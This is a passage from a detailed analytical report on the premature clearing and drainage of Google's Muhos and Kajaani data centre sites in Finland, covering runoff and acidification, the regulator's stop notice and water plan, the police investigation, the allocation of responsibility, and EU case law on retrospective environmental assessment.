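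According to Klöve, runoff risks can be identified before earthworks start, and a project as large as Muhos needs special care with water. The statements from 2025 support this, as several expert bodies had used maps and databases to point out the sulphur risk before any digging.

### From the August report to the October findings

The contractors at Muhos had trouble with large amounts of stormwater during the rainy end of the summer, according to documents that the news agency STT obtained (Uusitalo, 2026, *Muhoksen kunta tiesi, että datakeskustyömaa oli vaikeuksissa hulevesien kanssa jo elokuussa*). People from the site had contacted the municipality by 12 August. The same month, LVV received a report that water containing suspended solids was running from the site into the Oulujoki.

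LVV published more detailed findings on 22 October, after examining the drainage notification and other material from the company. It concluded that the methods in the notification did not show with sufficient certainty that the company could prevent and manage the effects on water. LVV also reported changes in the monitoring results that pointed to acidification, according to Demokraatti.

According to Uusitalo, LVV attributed the acidification to ditching, other excavation and land drainage in the area. This explains what caused it, but not whether the acid came from shale, sulphur in the till, acid sulphate soil or peat. LVV's phrase "pointing to acidification" is also weaker than a finding that the water has become acidic enough to cause harm.

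None of the press reports gives a pH value, a concentration of suspended solids or a sampling location, which makes it difficult to judge how serious the problem is. The pH scale is logarithmic, so a fall from 6.5 to 5.5 means ten times as many hydrogen ions, and salmon and trout begin to suffer at about 5.5. A fall from 6.5 to 6.3 would be much less worrying. It also matters whether the company took the samples from a ditch on the site or from the river.

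The monitoring evidence helps the authorities because it came from Tuike Finland itself, so the company cannot easily dismiss it as the work of an opponent. The company could still argue that the changes were small or natural, or that it has too few samples from before the felling for a comparison.

#### The condition of the river before the work

Information about the river is also limited. In its 2025 statement, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus said that only one year of data was available on bottom-dwelling animals in the lower Oulujoki for the 2012–2017 classification period. Most of the species typical of such a river were missing from the samples, taken at Laukka in 2013, which indicated a bad state. Algae from 2012 indicated a good state. The centre rated the lower river's biology as poor overall because the original habitats had disappeared.

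Hydropower stations regulate the river's flow daily and seasonally, which also affects its animals and plants. If a survey now finds few bottom-dwelling animals, it will be hard to tell how much of the loss the work at Muhos caused. The effects should be easier to detect in the ditches and small streams near the site.

Water from the site could also affect a fish farm at Montta, which raises salmon and trout to restock the river and the sea off Oulu. Fortum, which operates power stations on the river, pointed out in 2025 that the farm draws its water from the pool above the Montta power station. Fortum was worried about warm cooling water from the future data centre, but sediment or acidic water could reach the farm by the same route if it entered the river upstream.

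### The water plan and the decision of 24 November

On 22 October LVV asked for a detailed water management plan by 5 November. The plan had to cover heavy rain and snowmelt, according to *Finnish police open investigation into Google's Muhos data centre site* (Stanciuc, 2026). LVV also asked the company what maintenance, safety and environmental protection work the sites might need during the halt to prevent further damage.

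Two weeks was a short time for such a plan. The developer has to work out which way water flows from each part of the site, how much water a storm brings, how large the basins must be and where digging could expose sulphides. Rahko reported that LVV extended the deadline because the plan was demanding and the company had asked for time to prepare it carefully. Those were reasonable grounds, but the extension left the site without an accepted plan for longer during the autumn rains.

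LVV announced its assessment on 24 November, 33 days after it had asked for the plan. It found the measures specific enough to prevent harm such as water pollution, and said that the company could carry out the necessary water management work. According to Demokraatti, LVV set two conditions and made one recommendation:

- The company may build the embankments in its plan, but only to the extent necessary.
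- A certified sampler must be responsible for taking the water samples.
- The company should also use the results from automatic measuring stations in its reports.

Requiring a certified sampler makes the results more reliable, which is especially important when the police may want to use them. A sampler who visits every two weeks can easily miss a few hours of heavy runoff, but an automatic station that measures continuously will record it. Such stations usually measure pH, turbidity and conductivity, but not the concentration of each metal, so the company needs both methods.

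In October LVV found the methods in the drainage notification insufficient, and in November it accepted the measures in the new plan. These decisions do not contradict each other, because they concern different documents. The acceptance does not mean that the earlier ditching was lawful, and it is too early to know whether the new measures work.

#### Why a halted site may need digging

Seven weeks after the stop notice, Demokraatti reported in a headline that Google could do ditching work at Muhos. Ditches still need maintenance during the halt because the cleared ground produces runoff whether or not anyone is working there. Settling basins fill with sediment and need emptying, and ditch banks collapse. If nobody maintains them, water can take a new route and cut a channel through bare soil.

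New embankments and ditch dams can also reduce the damage, though building either requires moving some earth. An embankment can hold back water or turn it away from exposed soil. A dam in a ditch slows the flow and raises the water table, which keeps air away from sulphides.

The need to manage water is likely to be greatest in spring. Snow containing 100 millimetres of water, which is ordinary for the region in late winter, would release 330,000 cubic metres from the felled area, ten times as much as the rainfall in the earlier example. Most of it would run off within a few weeks. The halt at Muhos may last well beyond the spring melt, so the company could not leave the water until construction resumed.

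The stop notice from Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (LVV) covers only preparatory measures, so it leaves room for water protection work. An embankment that keeps sediment out of a stream protects the environment from earlier changes and does not prepare the site for a building. This is less clear if the embankment could later carry a road or form part of a levelled building plot. LVV limited the embankments to what is necessary, so it can object if the company uses water protection as a reason to continue construction.

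The limit also has an environmental reason, because digging a new ditch or basin could expose more sulphide-bearing soil. Without a map of the shale and the acid sulphate soils, the company is more likely to worsen the acidity while trying to control the sediment.

### The police investigation

By 14 October the police in Oulu had received two requests to investigate the Muhos project and were considering environmental degradation, among other possible offences, in a preliminary inquiry. Kemppainen (2026) reported this in *Oulun poliisille on tehty kaksi tutkintapyyntöä Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta*, eight days before LVV announced its own request. Koskela (2026) reported in *Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta yhteensä kolme tutkintapyyntöä poliisille* that there were three requests by 23 October, at least one of which alleged a breach of the Water Act. There were five by 29 October, when the police announced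 a criminal investigation.

The police are handling all five requests in one investigation. The suspected offence is *ympäristön turmeleminen*, which translates as environmental degradation or impairment of the environment. The police referred to "ambiguities and shortcomings in the drainage and water management" in a statement quoted in *Finland launches criminal probe of suspected environmental damage at Google data centre site* (Lehto and Luoma, 2026). They said they would examine these issues "among other things", so the investigation may widen. The police may also add other offences, according to Stanciuc.

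Reports differ on whether the investigation covers Kajaani too. The title of the police announcement mentions only the preparatory work for the Muhos data centre. The runoff evidence LVV has published also comes from Muhos.

Finnish police open a criminal investigation when there is reason to suspect an offence, which requires much less evidence than a conviction. The police expect this investigation to take a long time because the case is extensive, and aim to finish it during 2027. A prosecutor would then decide whether to bring charges.

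The investigation will probably need technical evidence from different seasons, as well as contracts and messages that show who planned the ditches. The new water works make the technical evidence harder to collect because they are changing the site while the police investigate it, so photographs, maps and samples from before the works could be important.

### What the offence requires

Chapter 48 of the Criminal Code defines environmental degradation. In the form in force when the felling began in March 2026, the basic offence has four main elements:

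- A person releases or leaves a substance in the environment, or alters the environment in some other way.
- The act breaks a law, an official order or a permit condition, or the person lacks a permit that the law requires.
- The act is likely to cause pollution, a comparable harmful change in the environment or a danger to health.
- The person acts intentionally or with gross negligence.

Sediment in runoff, or acid and metals from drained soil, could meet the first element. The ditching itself might count as altering the environment, but the harmful change would then have to be as serious as pollution.

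The second element may be harder to prove. A prosecutor could rely on the Water Act if the ditching needed a permit, or on the Environmental Protection Act if the company failed in its duty to prevent pollution. LVV's criticism of the drainage notification is relevant but does not settle whether the ditching needed a permit.

For the third element, a prosecutor has to prove only that the act was of a kind that tends to cause pollution, not that it did lasting damage to the Oulujoki. The lack of good earlier data on the river is therefore less of an obstacle than it would be in a claim for damages. The measured values still matter, because a court is unlikely to convict for a trivial amount of sediment.

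The fourth element depends on what the people in charge knew and did. The 2025 statement on the Muhos assessment documented the sulphur risk, and by 12 August the site had stormwater problems. If the contractors continued digging without better protection, a prosecutor could argue gross negligence. The defence could point to exceptional rain, any basins the company had already built and its efforts to get help from the municipality. The company's actions in the days after 12 August matter a good deal, but little has been published about them.

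#### Google's belief that the work was lawful

Google's belief that it could start work would not in itself be a defence. Under chapter 4 of the Criminal Code, a mistake about whether an act is lawful removes liability only if the mistake is clearly excusable, for example because the law is especially hard to understand or an authority gave wrong advice.

The municipality's confirmation in June might help Google's defence. It seems to help more with the clearing than with the runoff, because permission to start earthworks is not advice that muddy or acidic water may run into a river.

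### Penalties and the company's liability

The police are investigating the basic offence, which in March 2026 carried a fine or up to two years in prison. The aggravated offence carried four months to six years in prison. An offence can be aggravated if, for example, the damage or risk of damage is especially serious, but it must also be aggravated when assessed as a whole.

Only individuals can go to prison. In environmental cases, the court decides who was responsible for the work based on each person's duties, skills and actual influence on the decisions. The responsible person does not have to be the one who operated the excavator, and could be a site manager, a director or a consultant.

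A court can impose a corporate fine under chapter 9 of the Code if a company's management took part in the offence or allowed it, or if the company did not take the care needed to prevent it. It can do so even if nobody can identify the individual offender. It may also hold a company liable for the acts of a contractor working on its behalf, so Tuike Finland could not avoid liability merely by showing that another firm had dug the ditches.

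In March 2026 the corporate fine ranged from 850 to 850,000 euros. The maximum is about 3% of what Google paid for the land in Muhos and Kajaani. The court can also confiscate the financial benefit of an offence, including costs the offender saved. This could matter more than the fine if the company saved money on water protection.

Fines may be higher for later acts. EU member states had until 21 May 2026 to implement Directive 2024/1203 on environmental crime. For serious unlawful discharges, the directive requires the maximum corporate fine to be at least 5% of the company's worldwide turnover or 40 million euros. A court applies the law in force at the time of the act, unless a later law is more lenient. The felling began before the May deadline and the report of sediment in the Oulujoki came after it, so the date of each act could make a large difference to the fine.

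### Why a breach of the EIA Act is a separate matter

The EIA Act governs the order of a project's steps, so a developer can start too early without polluting anything. If Tuike Finland had felled the forest on frozen ground and left the soil and ditches alone, LVV could still have objected, but there would have been much less reason to suspect environmental degradation.

A developer with a finished assessment and every permit can still commit the offence by ignoring the permit conditions and letting polluted water into a river. The assessment would be no defence, and might count against the developer if it had described the risk.

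A court could therefore reject LVV's interpretation of the EIA Act and still convict someone over the runoff, or accept it and acquit everyone, for instance because the discharge was too small or nobody had been grossly negligent. LVV can try to stop early work through administrative compulsion, but only a criminal court can convict.

The new directive brings the two closer together by requiring member states to criminalise carrying out a project covered by the EIA Directive without development consent, if this causes or is likely to cause substantial environmental damage. An unfinished assessment is still not enough for a conviction, because the prosecutor has to prove both that consent was missing and that substantial damage occurred or was likely.

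## Who was responsible for preventing the early start

Google told LVV that felling began at both sites in early March 2026. The agency told the company to stop seven months later, when the felling was already finished. The developer, its advisers, two municipalities and at least two state bodies knew something about the plans during that time.

### Google and Tuike Finland

As the developer, Tuike Finland was primarily responsible for waiting for the assessments. It knew the rules from its own programme for Otanmäki, and from May 2026 it also knew that LVV considered an assessment necessary for the felling at Muhos.

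Emails obtained by STT show that Google understood LVV's answer. On 28 May Julia Payne, a strategic negotiator at Google, wrote to Mikko Kari, the technical director of Muhos, that the company was aware of LVV's position and that it would really delay the project. In another message, reported by Demokraatti, she wrote that LVV still required an assessment because of the number of hectares. She did not dispute LVV's view in either quoted message. The quoted messages do not show who at Google decided to continue felling until August.

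Google's country director, Antti Järvinen, apologised in interviews in October. Demokraatti's *Mediat* (2026) reports that he said the company had based its decision on its best understanding of the law and that it alone was responsible. He would not tell *Helsingin Sanomat* whether Google had broken the law or which mistakes it had made.

In its written reply to LVV, Google also accepted full responsibility for the preparatory work, but said that it had contacted building control, the Forest Centre and LVV before starting. It said that it and its local planning advisers had understood from talks with the authorities that everyone agreed the work was lawful, according to Demokraatti's *Näin Google selittää hakkuitaan viranomaisille* (2026). When Yle asked Järvinen which authorities had known about the felling plans, he left it to them to comment.

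In its reply, Google describes the June meetings and notifications about earthworks in detail, which helps explain why it thought it could dig in the summer. It says little about the tree felling in March or why it thought that was allowed.

### Consultants and contractors

Sweco prepared the assessment programme for Otanmäki, and Ramboll prepared arguments for the request Tuike Finland sent to LVV in April. This work does not show that either consultancy advised the company to start felling in March. Google has referred to the views of its local planning advisers, but STT's account does not name them. If they approved the felling, Google may have a complaint against them, but the developer still holds the duty under the EIA Act.

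Published accounts do not name the logging and earthmoving contractors. A contractor can reasonably ask to see the forest-use declaration before felling, but is less likely to know how far an environmental assessment has progressed. The forest companies UPM and Stora Enso bought some of the timber, but no published evidence shows that they knew the assessment was unfinished.

Sari Multala, the minister of climate and the environment, called the felling a serious neglect if Google and its subcontractors had really carried it out in this way, Leinonen reported. According to Xinhua, she said that responsibility runs through the subcontracting chain and ultimately rests with the international company. Järvinen accepted the same principle in a statement a week later. Even if the company is ultimately responsible, the contractors still have some duties, since individuals can be liable for pollution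 they cause.

### The municipalities

Muhos planned the land use for the project, supervised compliance with the Building Act through its building control, and stood to gain from the investment.

The municipal council approved the local detailed plan in March, the month the felling began (Vainio and Uusitalo, 2026, *Rakennusteollisuuden yritykset varaavat jo tontteja Muhokselta*). In LVV's view, felling needed a landscape-work permit from the day of that approval. If so, building control had reason to intervene during the spring, regardless of what the EIA Act required.

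Kari received Payne's message on 28 May, so at least one senior official knew of LVV's decision by then. Google says that in early June building control confirmed which works could start without a landscape-work or building permit, including stripping topsoil, ditching and quarrying. It is not clear whether Kari had told the building inspector about LVV's position, or whether the inspector thought it applied only to the felling.

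The municipality said that LVV was responsible for supervision, but that it was still examining whether it could have acted better itself (Kallio 2026, *Muhos yrittää ottaa Google-jupakasta opiksi*). The municipality is right about the EIA Act, but its argument is weaker for the Building Act, because municipal building control supervises that Act.

Multala could not say what role a municipality has in such supervision and found it hard to judge how much the municipalities had known, according to Demokraatti's *USU* (2026). She named LVV as the competent authority and said its announcement had not dealt with the municipality's role.

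The leaders of Muhos said in October that they had relied largely on media reports during the controversy (Salmela, 2026, *Muhoksen kunnanjohto kertoo olleensa pitkälle mediatietojen varassa Google-kohussa*). That may be true of the public dispute in the autumn, but it cannot be true of the whole year, given the emails of May and August.

Muhos has about 9,000 inhabitants, and a project this large would test the building control of any municipality that small. Kari denied a claim that Muhos had no building inspector and called the situation completely normal (Virtanen, 2026, *Muhoksen tekninen johtaja kiistää rakennusvalvonnan kriisin*).

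#### The stormwater in August

The municipal manager, Kimmo Hinno, wrote to Kari about the runoff on 12 August and said it was presumably the municipality's job to channel the water away safely. He later told STT that, as far as he remembered, he had told Google to start dealing with the problem. He declined to say more.

Kari told STT that the municipality had in principle trusted those carrying out the project to plan and do the work. After hearing of the problems, the municipality discussed them with the developer, and its representatives visited the site. Kari also complained about the fuss over brown water in a single ditch, but LVV's October findings also included signs of acidification.

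The law partly supports Kari's position. Property owners are normally responsible for handling the stormwater that forms on their land, which here meant Tuike Finland. A municipality organises stormwater management mainly in areas with a detailed plan. The Muhos plan was under appeal, and nobody had yet built the drainage systems it provided for. But the municipality knew about the trouble about two weeks before LVV did, and the published accounts do not show that it warned the agency.

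#### Kajaani

There is less evidence about Kajaani. The city was preparing the plan for the site. In August it accepted a notification of noisy work there, so by then it knew the company intended to quarry. What its officials knew about the felling in March is not public.

### The Forest Centre

The Finnish Forest Centre probably had the clearest early warning, because it received the felling declarations, and the one for Muhos covered an area well above the limit in the EIA Act.

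However, the Centre does not decide whether a project needs an environmental assessment. Google says it contacted the Centre before work started, but the Centre's account of that contact is not public, and it is not known whether the Centre told LVV. If the Centre had passed on the Muhos declaration before March, LVV could have objected before the first trees were felled.

### The ELY Centres and LVV

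The ELY Centres knew the plans in detail, but no felling had begun when they handed over the assessments at the end of 2025, so they had nothing to stop.

There is little evidence that the handover, two months before the felling, was to blame for what followed. The new agency gave a clear answer to the company's request of 30 April within weeks.

LVV's next actions are harder to defend. There is no public record of it checking the Muhos site between its reply in May and late August, when it heard about the runoff. It attended a site meeting on 28 August to find out what was going on and asked Tuike Finland for a written explanation. The company replied on 2 September that the water works had begun in August, but did not give a date.

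It is unclear whether LVV realised in May that the felling had already started. If the company had described it only as a plan, LVV could reasonably have expected the company to wait. But if LVV knew the felling was under way, it could have sent the same kind of notice in May that it sent in October. *Helsingin Sanomat* later tracked the felling with satellite data, so LVV could have checked without visiting Muhos.

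Google also says a land-use expert at LVV told it the planned works could start during the assessment if they complied with section 109 of the Building Act. If so, different parts of the agency gave the company different signals. But the advice was conditional, Google did not specify which works it covered, and Demokraatti pointed out that felling had begun months earlier.

#### Supervision that worked, or came too late

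The halt can be taken as evidence that supervision works. LVV halted work on one of the largest investments in Finland 27 days after the prime minister appeared at its announcement and 39 days after the agency's first reported site meeting. It did so without a court case or a fine. The company had not started constructing any data centre buildings, and the authorities had not yet decided on the main permits.

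Supervision came too late to protect the forest, and some of the felling took place after LVV had said that an assessment was necessary. Outsiders also did much to make the matter public. Kaleva published the nature conservation association's suspicion of illegal felling on 17 September, and LVV sent its formal questions the next day. LVV had already been asking about the runoff, so it was not simply reacting to the news, but the published record does not show that it investigated the felling before then.

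The system could stop further earthworks once LVV acted, but it had no working way to link a felling declaration in one office to an unfinished assessment in another.

### The interests that favoured speed

Clearing the land in 2026 would have let Google start building as soon as it had the permits, and Payne's email shows that the company was worried about delay.

Google's Koley said the construction phase of the 13-billion-euro investment plan would support over 37,000 jobs nationwide and add 3.6 billion euros a year to Finland's gross domestic product, a little over 1% of the total. Once complete, the facilities would support thousands of permanent jobs. These are the company's own estimates, and the announcement does not include the method. "Supported" jobs usually include work at suppliers and in local services, so the 37,000 figure is not the number of people who would work on the building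 sites.

Google also expected electricity users to benefit. A study it commissioned found that placing a hypothetical one-gigawatt data centre load in the Oulu–Kajaani region instead of southern Finland could save consumers 520 million euros over 20 years, according to Frances and Vens (2026), in *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland*. That averages 26 million euros a year. The study compared two locations, so it does not show whether consumers would pay more or less without the data centre.

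Prime Minister Petteri Orpo supported the plan. He said it would boost the economy and played down concerns that it would use too much energy and push up power prices, as Lehto and Luoma reported.

The municipalities expected jobs and economic growth. Construction companies were already reserving plots in Muhos in September, and Kajaani and Hamina expected hundreds of new jobs at first, according to Vainio and Uusitalo. The municipalities could not or would not say how Google would divide the money between them.

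In the accounts of the dispute, neither Muhos nor Kajaani has given a public estimate of its future tax income. A municipality would receive property tax on the land and buildings, and income tax from residents who found work. The property tax does not cover the servers, which make up much of a data centre's cost, so the size of the investment is a poor guide to municipal income.

Google has also promised to pay for local energy projects, such as solar panels on municipal housing and heat pumps in schools and sports centres. One of these caused a dispute in November. Virtanen (2026) reported in *Muhoksen uusi rakennustarkastaja voi olla esteellinen Google-asioissa* that Muhos's new building inspector has ties to an ice rink due to receive money from a Google-funded solar project, and that an expert considered the suspicion of a conflict of interest credible. The expert's opinion concerns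 who should handle Google's future applications. It does not explain the events of the spring, because a different inspector was in office when the work began.

These interests gave the municipalities a reason to want the project to move quickly. They are not evidence that anyone improperly influenced a decision.

### The electricity tax dispute

A year before the felling, the municipalities had reason to fear that Google might not build at all, because the government wanted to move data centres from the lower electricity tax class to the general one. The finance ministry, Valtiovarainministeriö, explained in the bill that the government needed the money partly because it had dropped a plan to raise value added tax on sweets and chocolate.

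The tax would rise from 0.05 to 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the city of Kajaani (Kajaanin kaupunki). A data centre that uses 100 megawatts around the clock would pay about 19 million euros more a year. If the Muhos site ran at full load all year, the extra tax would be 190 to 250 million euros, based on the nature conservation association's estimate of 1 to 1.3 gigawatts.

Järvinen said Google had to reconsider how much it dared to invest in Finland and when, because nobody wanted to operate in such an unpredictable environment. The industry association Teknologiateollisuus (2025) quoted him in its objection to the tax rise. The city of Kajaani noted that the reassessment covered both Muhos and Kajaani.

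The municipality of Muhos (Muhoksen kunta) also opposed the change, arguing that investors had been interested in Finland mainly because of the low tax and that the country seemed to have lost this advantage. A 2025 budget motion in Parliament (Eduskunta), *Talousarvioaloite TAA 1/2025 vp*, took the opposite view, attributing most of the interest to cheap, clean electricity, a stable grid, clean water and a cool climate. It cited an estimate that the tax relief could cost the state up to 600 million euros a year by 2035.

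The government was divided as well. Orpo's National Coalition Party was particularly worried that Google would drop its projects in Kajaani and Muhos, according to MTV Uutiset. The government approved the bill but was preparing other support to replace the tax relief.

Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö VaVM 28/2025 vp* (2025) records that the tax section of Parliament's Finance Committee heard Järvinen, among others. In the plenary debate, the Social Democrat Lauri Lyly called the tax increase short-sighted and harmful to the economy as a whole (Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 129/2025 rd* (2025)). Opposition to the increase therefore extended beyond Google and the municipalities that hoped to host it.

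*Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax* (Kavanagh, 2025) reported on 27 November 2025 that Google had paused its plans. Finland nevertheless removed the tax relief, according to Blackridge Research's *Finland Removes Data Center Power Tax Breaks*. It is less clear what happened to the replacement support.

Google stayed after the reported pause. The felling declaration for Otanmäki reached the Forest Centre within about two months, in January, and the 13-billion-euro announcement followed in September. This suggests that the projects did not depend on the low tax, although Google may have been counting on the replacement support. The dispute probably made the municipalities more anxious to keep the investment, but no published source links it to how they or LVV supervised the sites.

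### Local and political reactions

Relations between Google and Muhos started badly. The first visitors came in November 2023, and for months the company did not tell the municipalities its name. According to Kallio (2026), in *Google tuli pohjoiseen niin salassa, että Muhoksen johto meinasi heittää yhtiön ulos*, the leaders of Muhos almost threw the visitors out of the municipal offices. By September 2026, Hinno was on stage in Helsinki with Orpo and Google's investment chief, Ruth Porat. When asked that month how far the work in Muhos had progressed, he said reporters would have to ask Google.

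Opponents in the region had appealed against the detailed plans, and the nature conservation association pressed the authorities to act. Laukka (2026) reported in *Kansanedustajat tyrmistyivät Googlen hakkuista* that members of Parliament from the Oulu constituency were dismayed by the felling and demanded that Google pay full compensation. It is unclear who would receive the compensation, since Google owned the forest. A neighbour or fish farm harmed by the runoff would have a simpler claim.

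Multala was also critical, although her party had worried most about losing the investment. She considered the neglect serious partly because the assessment is when citizens and organisations are heard, which she thought especially important for data centres. But she confirmed that Google would face no sanction for the felling under the current assessment law. Parliament was considering stricter rules on breaches of environmental permitting requirements.

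## What a late assessment can still change

Both assessments have to compare building a data centre with not building one. The EIA reports will describe a choice that Tuike Finland has already partly made by felling much of the forest.

### The baseline

The baseline is the state of the environment against which an assessment measures a project's effects. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus called the description of the area's present state the starting point of the Muhos assessment, because it influences which effects the developer studies and how significant they appear.

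After the felling, "present state" could mean either the forest as it stood before March 2026 or the cleared land. If all the felled land lies inside the project areas, about 241 hectares remain uncleared at Muhos and a little over 205 at Otanmäki. If the cleared land is the baseline, the assessment of the Muhos data centre could include the loss of at most 241 hectares of forest. It would exclude the 330 hectares already felled and the carbon they stored.

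The data centre's effects on water could look positive, because a finished site with settling basins may well release cleaner water than bare, ditched soil, though probably not cleaner than the forest did.

The forest that Tuike Finland described in the EIA programme is a better baseline than the cleared land. The figures the ELY Centre requested on the tree stand and deforestation would mean little if the company started from the land as it is after felling. LVV can require additions if a report leaves out the felling.

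Most of the forest was commercial, so even without the data centre an owner would probably have felled and replanted parts of it over the years. The museum in Oulu made a similar point in 2025, reminding the company that commercial forest does not hide buildings permanently. The alternative to building is therefore a managed forest with some clear-cuts. The company should state how much ordinary felling it assumes, because a high figure would make the loss caused by the data centre look smaller.

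### Surveys from before the felling

The company can describe the lost forest only from information collected while it was standing. A good deal of this information exists for Muhos, and the table lists the main fieldwork that Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus reviewed.

| Subject | Fieldwork | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation and habitats | June 2024, and June 2025 for the access road | 13 valuable sites |
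| Breeding birds | Nine days in 2024, plus separate surveys of owls, grouse and birds of prey | A valuable bird area near the site |
| Flying squirrel | Spring 2024 | None found |
| Dragonflies | Summer 2024 | No breeding sites of the four protected species sought |
| Bats | Six nights in 2024 and 2025 | A few northern bats |
| Otter | Visits in 2024, with and without snow | No tracks |
| Moor frog | Eight person-days in 2024 and 2025 | One breeding site |

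These surveys are recent enough to use, and the centre found the work on protected species such as bats and frogs appropriate. But the company had not shown on a map where its surveyors had been, so the centre could not tell whether they had checked every suitable place. In 2025 this was a minor problem, because surveyors could still visit any place they had missed. The consultants can still draw the maps if they kept their field records, but if the maps show that surveyors missed part of the felled area, it is too late to survey that part.

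The effect on lynx is harder to assess late. The centre wanted observations from different seasons over a long period to show how important the area was to large predators, but new snow-track counts at Muhos would only show how lynx use the site now that it has been cleared.

Other information was less affected by the felling. Satellite images and forestry records can show the age and extent of the trees. The black shale is still in the ground, although digging may have disturbed it. The company had installed groundwater pipes by 2025, so it may have measurements from before the work. The authorities were due to finish a new classification of the Oulujoki by the end of 2025. Its data, from 2017 to 2023, should give a more recent picture of the river before the felling than the samples from 2012 and 2013.

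### EU law on assessing after the fact

The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted late assessments, but only under strict conditions. It set out the main ones in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008), case C-215/06. Irish law let developers who had built without permission apply for "retention permission", even when the project should have been assessed first. Planning authorities had to do no more than send a warning letter, and developers who applied before enforcement began could keep what they had built.

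Retention permission had the same effect as an ordinary permit, and the authorities could grant it without exceptional circumstances. The Court held that this breached the directive, according to the summary of the judgment on vLex. A member state may let developers put a project in order afterwards, but only in exceptional cases. The procedure must not become the norm or make it easier to get round the rules, as Agence Europe's *Ireland found guilty of failing to fully transcribe environmental impact assessments directive* reported. The Court was concerned that a developer who can count on permission later has little reason to check beforehand whether a project needs an assessment.

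The same case concerned a wind farm at Derrybrien, one of the largest in Europe at the time. Ireland still did not remedy the missing assessment, so the Commission took it back to court. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures* explains that under the second judgment, C-261/18, every authority concerned must use its powers to remedy a missing assessment, for example by suspending or revoking a permit while the developer carries one out. In 2019 the Court ordered Ireland to pay 5 million euros, plus 15,000 euros for each day of further delay. The Irish planning board refused retrospective permission in 2022, and the operator decided to close the wind farm after about 16 years of operation. A late assessment can therefore still end in a refusal, at least when a court penalises continued delay.

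*Comune di Corridonia* (2017), joined cases C-196/16 and C-197/16, is the more useful judgment on the baseline. It concerned two biogas plants in the Marche region of Italy, which the authorities had approved under regional rules without first examining whether they needed an assessment. An Italian court annulled the approvals, and the companies then sought an assessment of plants that were already running. The Court of Justice allowed this on two conditions:

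- The national rules must not give developers a way to avoid the directive.
- The assessment must cover the plant's effects since its completion as well as its future effects.

#### How the judgments apply to the Google sites

If the authorities apply the second condition to Muhos by analogy, the EIA report will have to include the loss of the forest and any sediment or acid that has reached the water since March 2026. The cleared land could not then serve as the baseline.

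The Irish and Italian cases are only partly analogous, because developers there had finished their projects before anyone assessed them. Google has not started the data centre buildings, and the authorities have not granted the main permits. If the project is the data centre, the assessments can still come before the authorities' consent, as the directive requires, and are late only for the site work. The judgments in those cases apply more directly to the felling at Muhos if a court treats it as a separate project that needed its own assessment.

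The duty to deal with the consequences also applies differently in Finland, because no environmental permit has been granted for LVV to revoke. LVV can prevent further work and make sure that the reports cover the damage already done, and the permit authorities can set conditions based on those reports. In *Wells* (2004), the Court also held that a member state must make good harm caused by a missing assessment. A neighbour or fish farm relying on that judgment would have to prove a loss and show that the missing assessment caused it.

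An English dispute over a glass factory shows how national authorities can apply the exception. In the judgment, available from The National Archives, the claimant argued that the councils had to issue a stop notice and could not lawfully grant permission afterwards. The councils and the factory's owner, Quinn Glass, argued that retrospective permission could be proper. The High Court agreed, but said an authority might consider whether permission would give the developer an advantage it ought to be denied. Google may have such an advantage, because it will have cleared land when the assessments end.

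### What the halt can still protect

A late assessment can most clearly benefit the land that Google has not cleared, which is more than 440 hectares across the two sites if the felling stayed inside the project areas. Some of that land may be clear-cuts or power line corridors rather than forest. The published documents do not show how many of the 13 valuable sites at Muhos are still intact.

Land outside the site could benefit too. In 2024, surveyors found two adults of a specially protected moth (in Finnish, *suovenhokas*) on Rahkasuo, a mire southwest of the surveyed area. The moth's caterpillars feed on cloudberry and bog rosemary, so a drier mire could harm them. Nobody has shown that the ditching affects Rahkasuo, but Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus told the company to consider the mire carefully in further planning.

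Many decisions about the layout also remain open. The company did not give the routes of the power lines to the Pyhänselkä substation or the size and height of the buildings in the EIA programme. It plans one or possibly two 400-kilovolt connections, and the assessment could compare separate routes with a shared corridor. The assessment could also lead the company to change the position of buildings and fences so that animals can still cross the area.

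The number of buildings may not be settled. In September 2026 Demokraatti described the Muhos project as two data centre buildings, whereas the programme has nine, though the two may be only the first phase. If the nine buildings shared the project area equally, two would need about 127 hectares, leaving some 200 hectares of cleared land with no immediate use. The company could replant part of that land, or at least keep it covered with vegetation until construction requires it.

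The assessment can still be useful after the clearing, because it could affect where the company excavates. Opponents of the halt could argue that the clearing has already settled the layout in practice, since building on bare ground is cheaper than felling more trees and the municipality has a 26-million-euro land-use agreement with Tuike Finland, according to Demokraatti. They have a fair point about the cleared land, and building there may now be the best way to spare the remaining forest if the ground is suitable. But if the shale mapping shows high sulphur levels under part of the clearing, the company may have good reason to keep heavy excavation away from it.

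Drainage is also a strong reason for a halt, because the damage depends on what is done next. Further digging could expose more sulphides, and the design of the permanent stormwater system has not been settled. LVV also said that the Muhos water plan must include independent monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Pauses Major Google Data-Center Site Preparation, Orders Muhos Water Plan* (2026). The monitoring results could help the company design the stormwater system, although a few months of measurements from a halted site will not show how the water behaves during construction.

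Restoration can replace only some of what the felling destroyed. Planted seedlings can grow into a young forest within a couple of decades, so the young stands at Muhos are easier to replace than old trees or a drained mire. Replanting is slower where topsoil has been stripped. The ELY Centre asked the company to say which measures it will definitely carry out, and to leave uncertain measures out of its assessment of the effects. By that standard, Google's plan to plant trees on 130 hectares should reduce the estimated harm only if the company commits to it.

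### Delay and deterrence

The main argument against the halt is that it came too late to save the trees and now mostly delays the project. Meanwhile the soil lies bare, so a long halt itself harms the environment.

Google would have had to wait for the assessments to get its permits even if LVV had let the earthworks continue, so most of this delay does not come from LVV's notice. The notice mainly stops Google from preparing the ground while it waits. That could delay the buildings if earthworks are the slowest part of the schedule, although Google did not plan to start construction before 2027.

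A stronger objection to the halt is that it leaves soil bare. LVV has partly addressed this by allowing the necessary water works at Muhos, and continuing the earthmoving would have exposed more ground. A developer could still ask to cover or sow the bare areas before the snow melts, which would be easier to justify than levelling them for buildings.

The halt has a weakness as a deterrent because it stops Google from gaining more time but does not take back the time it has already gained. A company that obeyed the rules would start felling only after its assessment ended and it had the necessary permits. At Muhos the felling took about six months, and Google will not have to repeat it. If a pause is the only consequence, another developer could reasonably decide that early clearing is worth the risk.

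The police investigation, bad publicity and closer scrutiny of later permit applications may do more to discourage early clearing, but none of them is certain to harm the company much.

### Pine Island and Santiago

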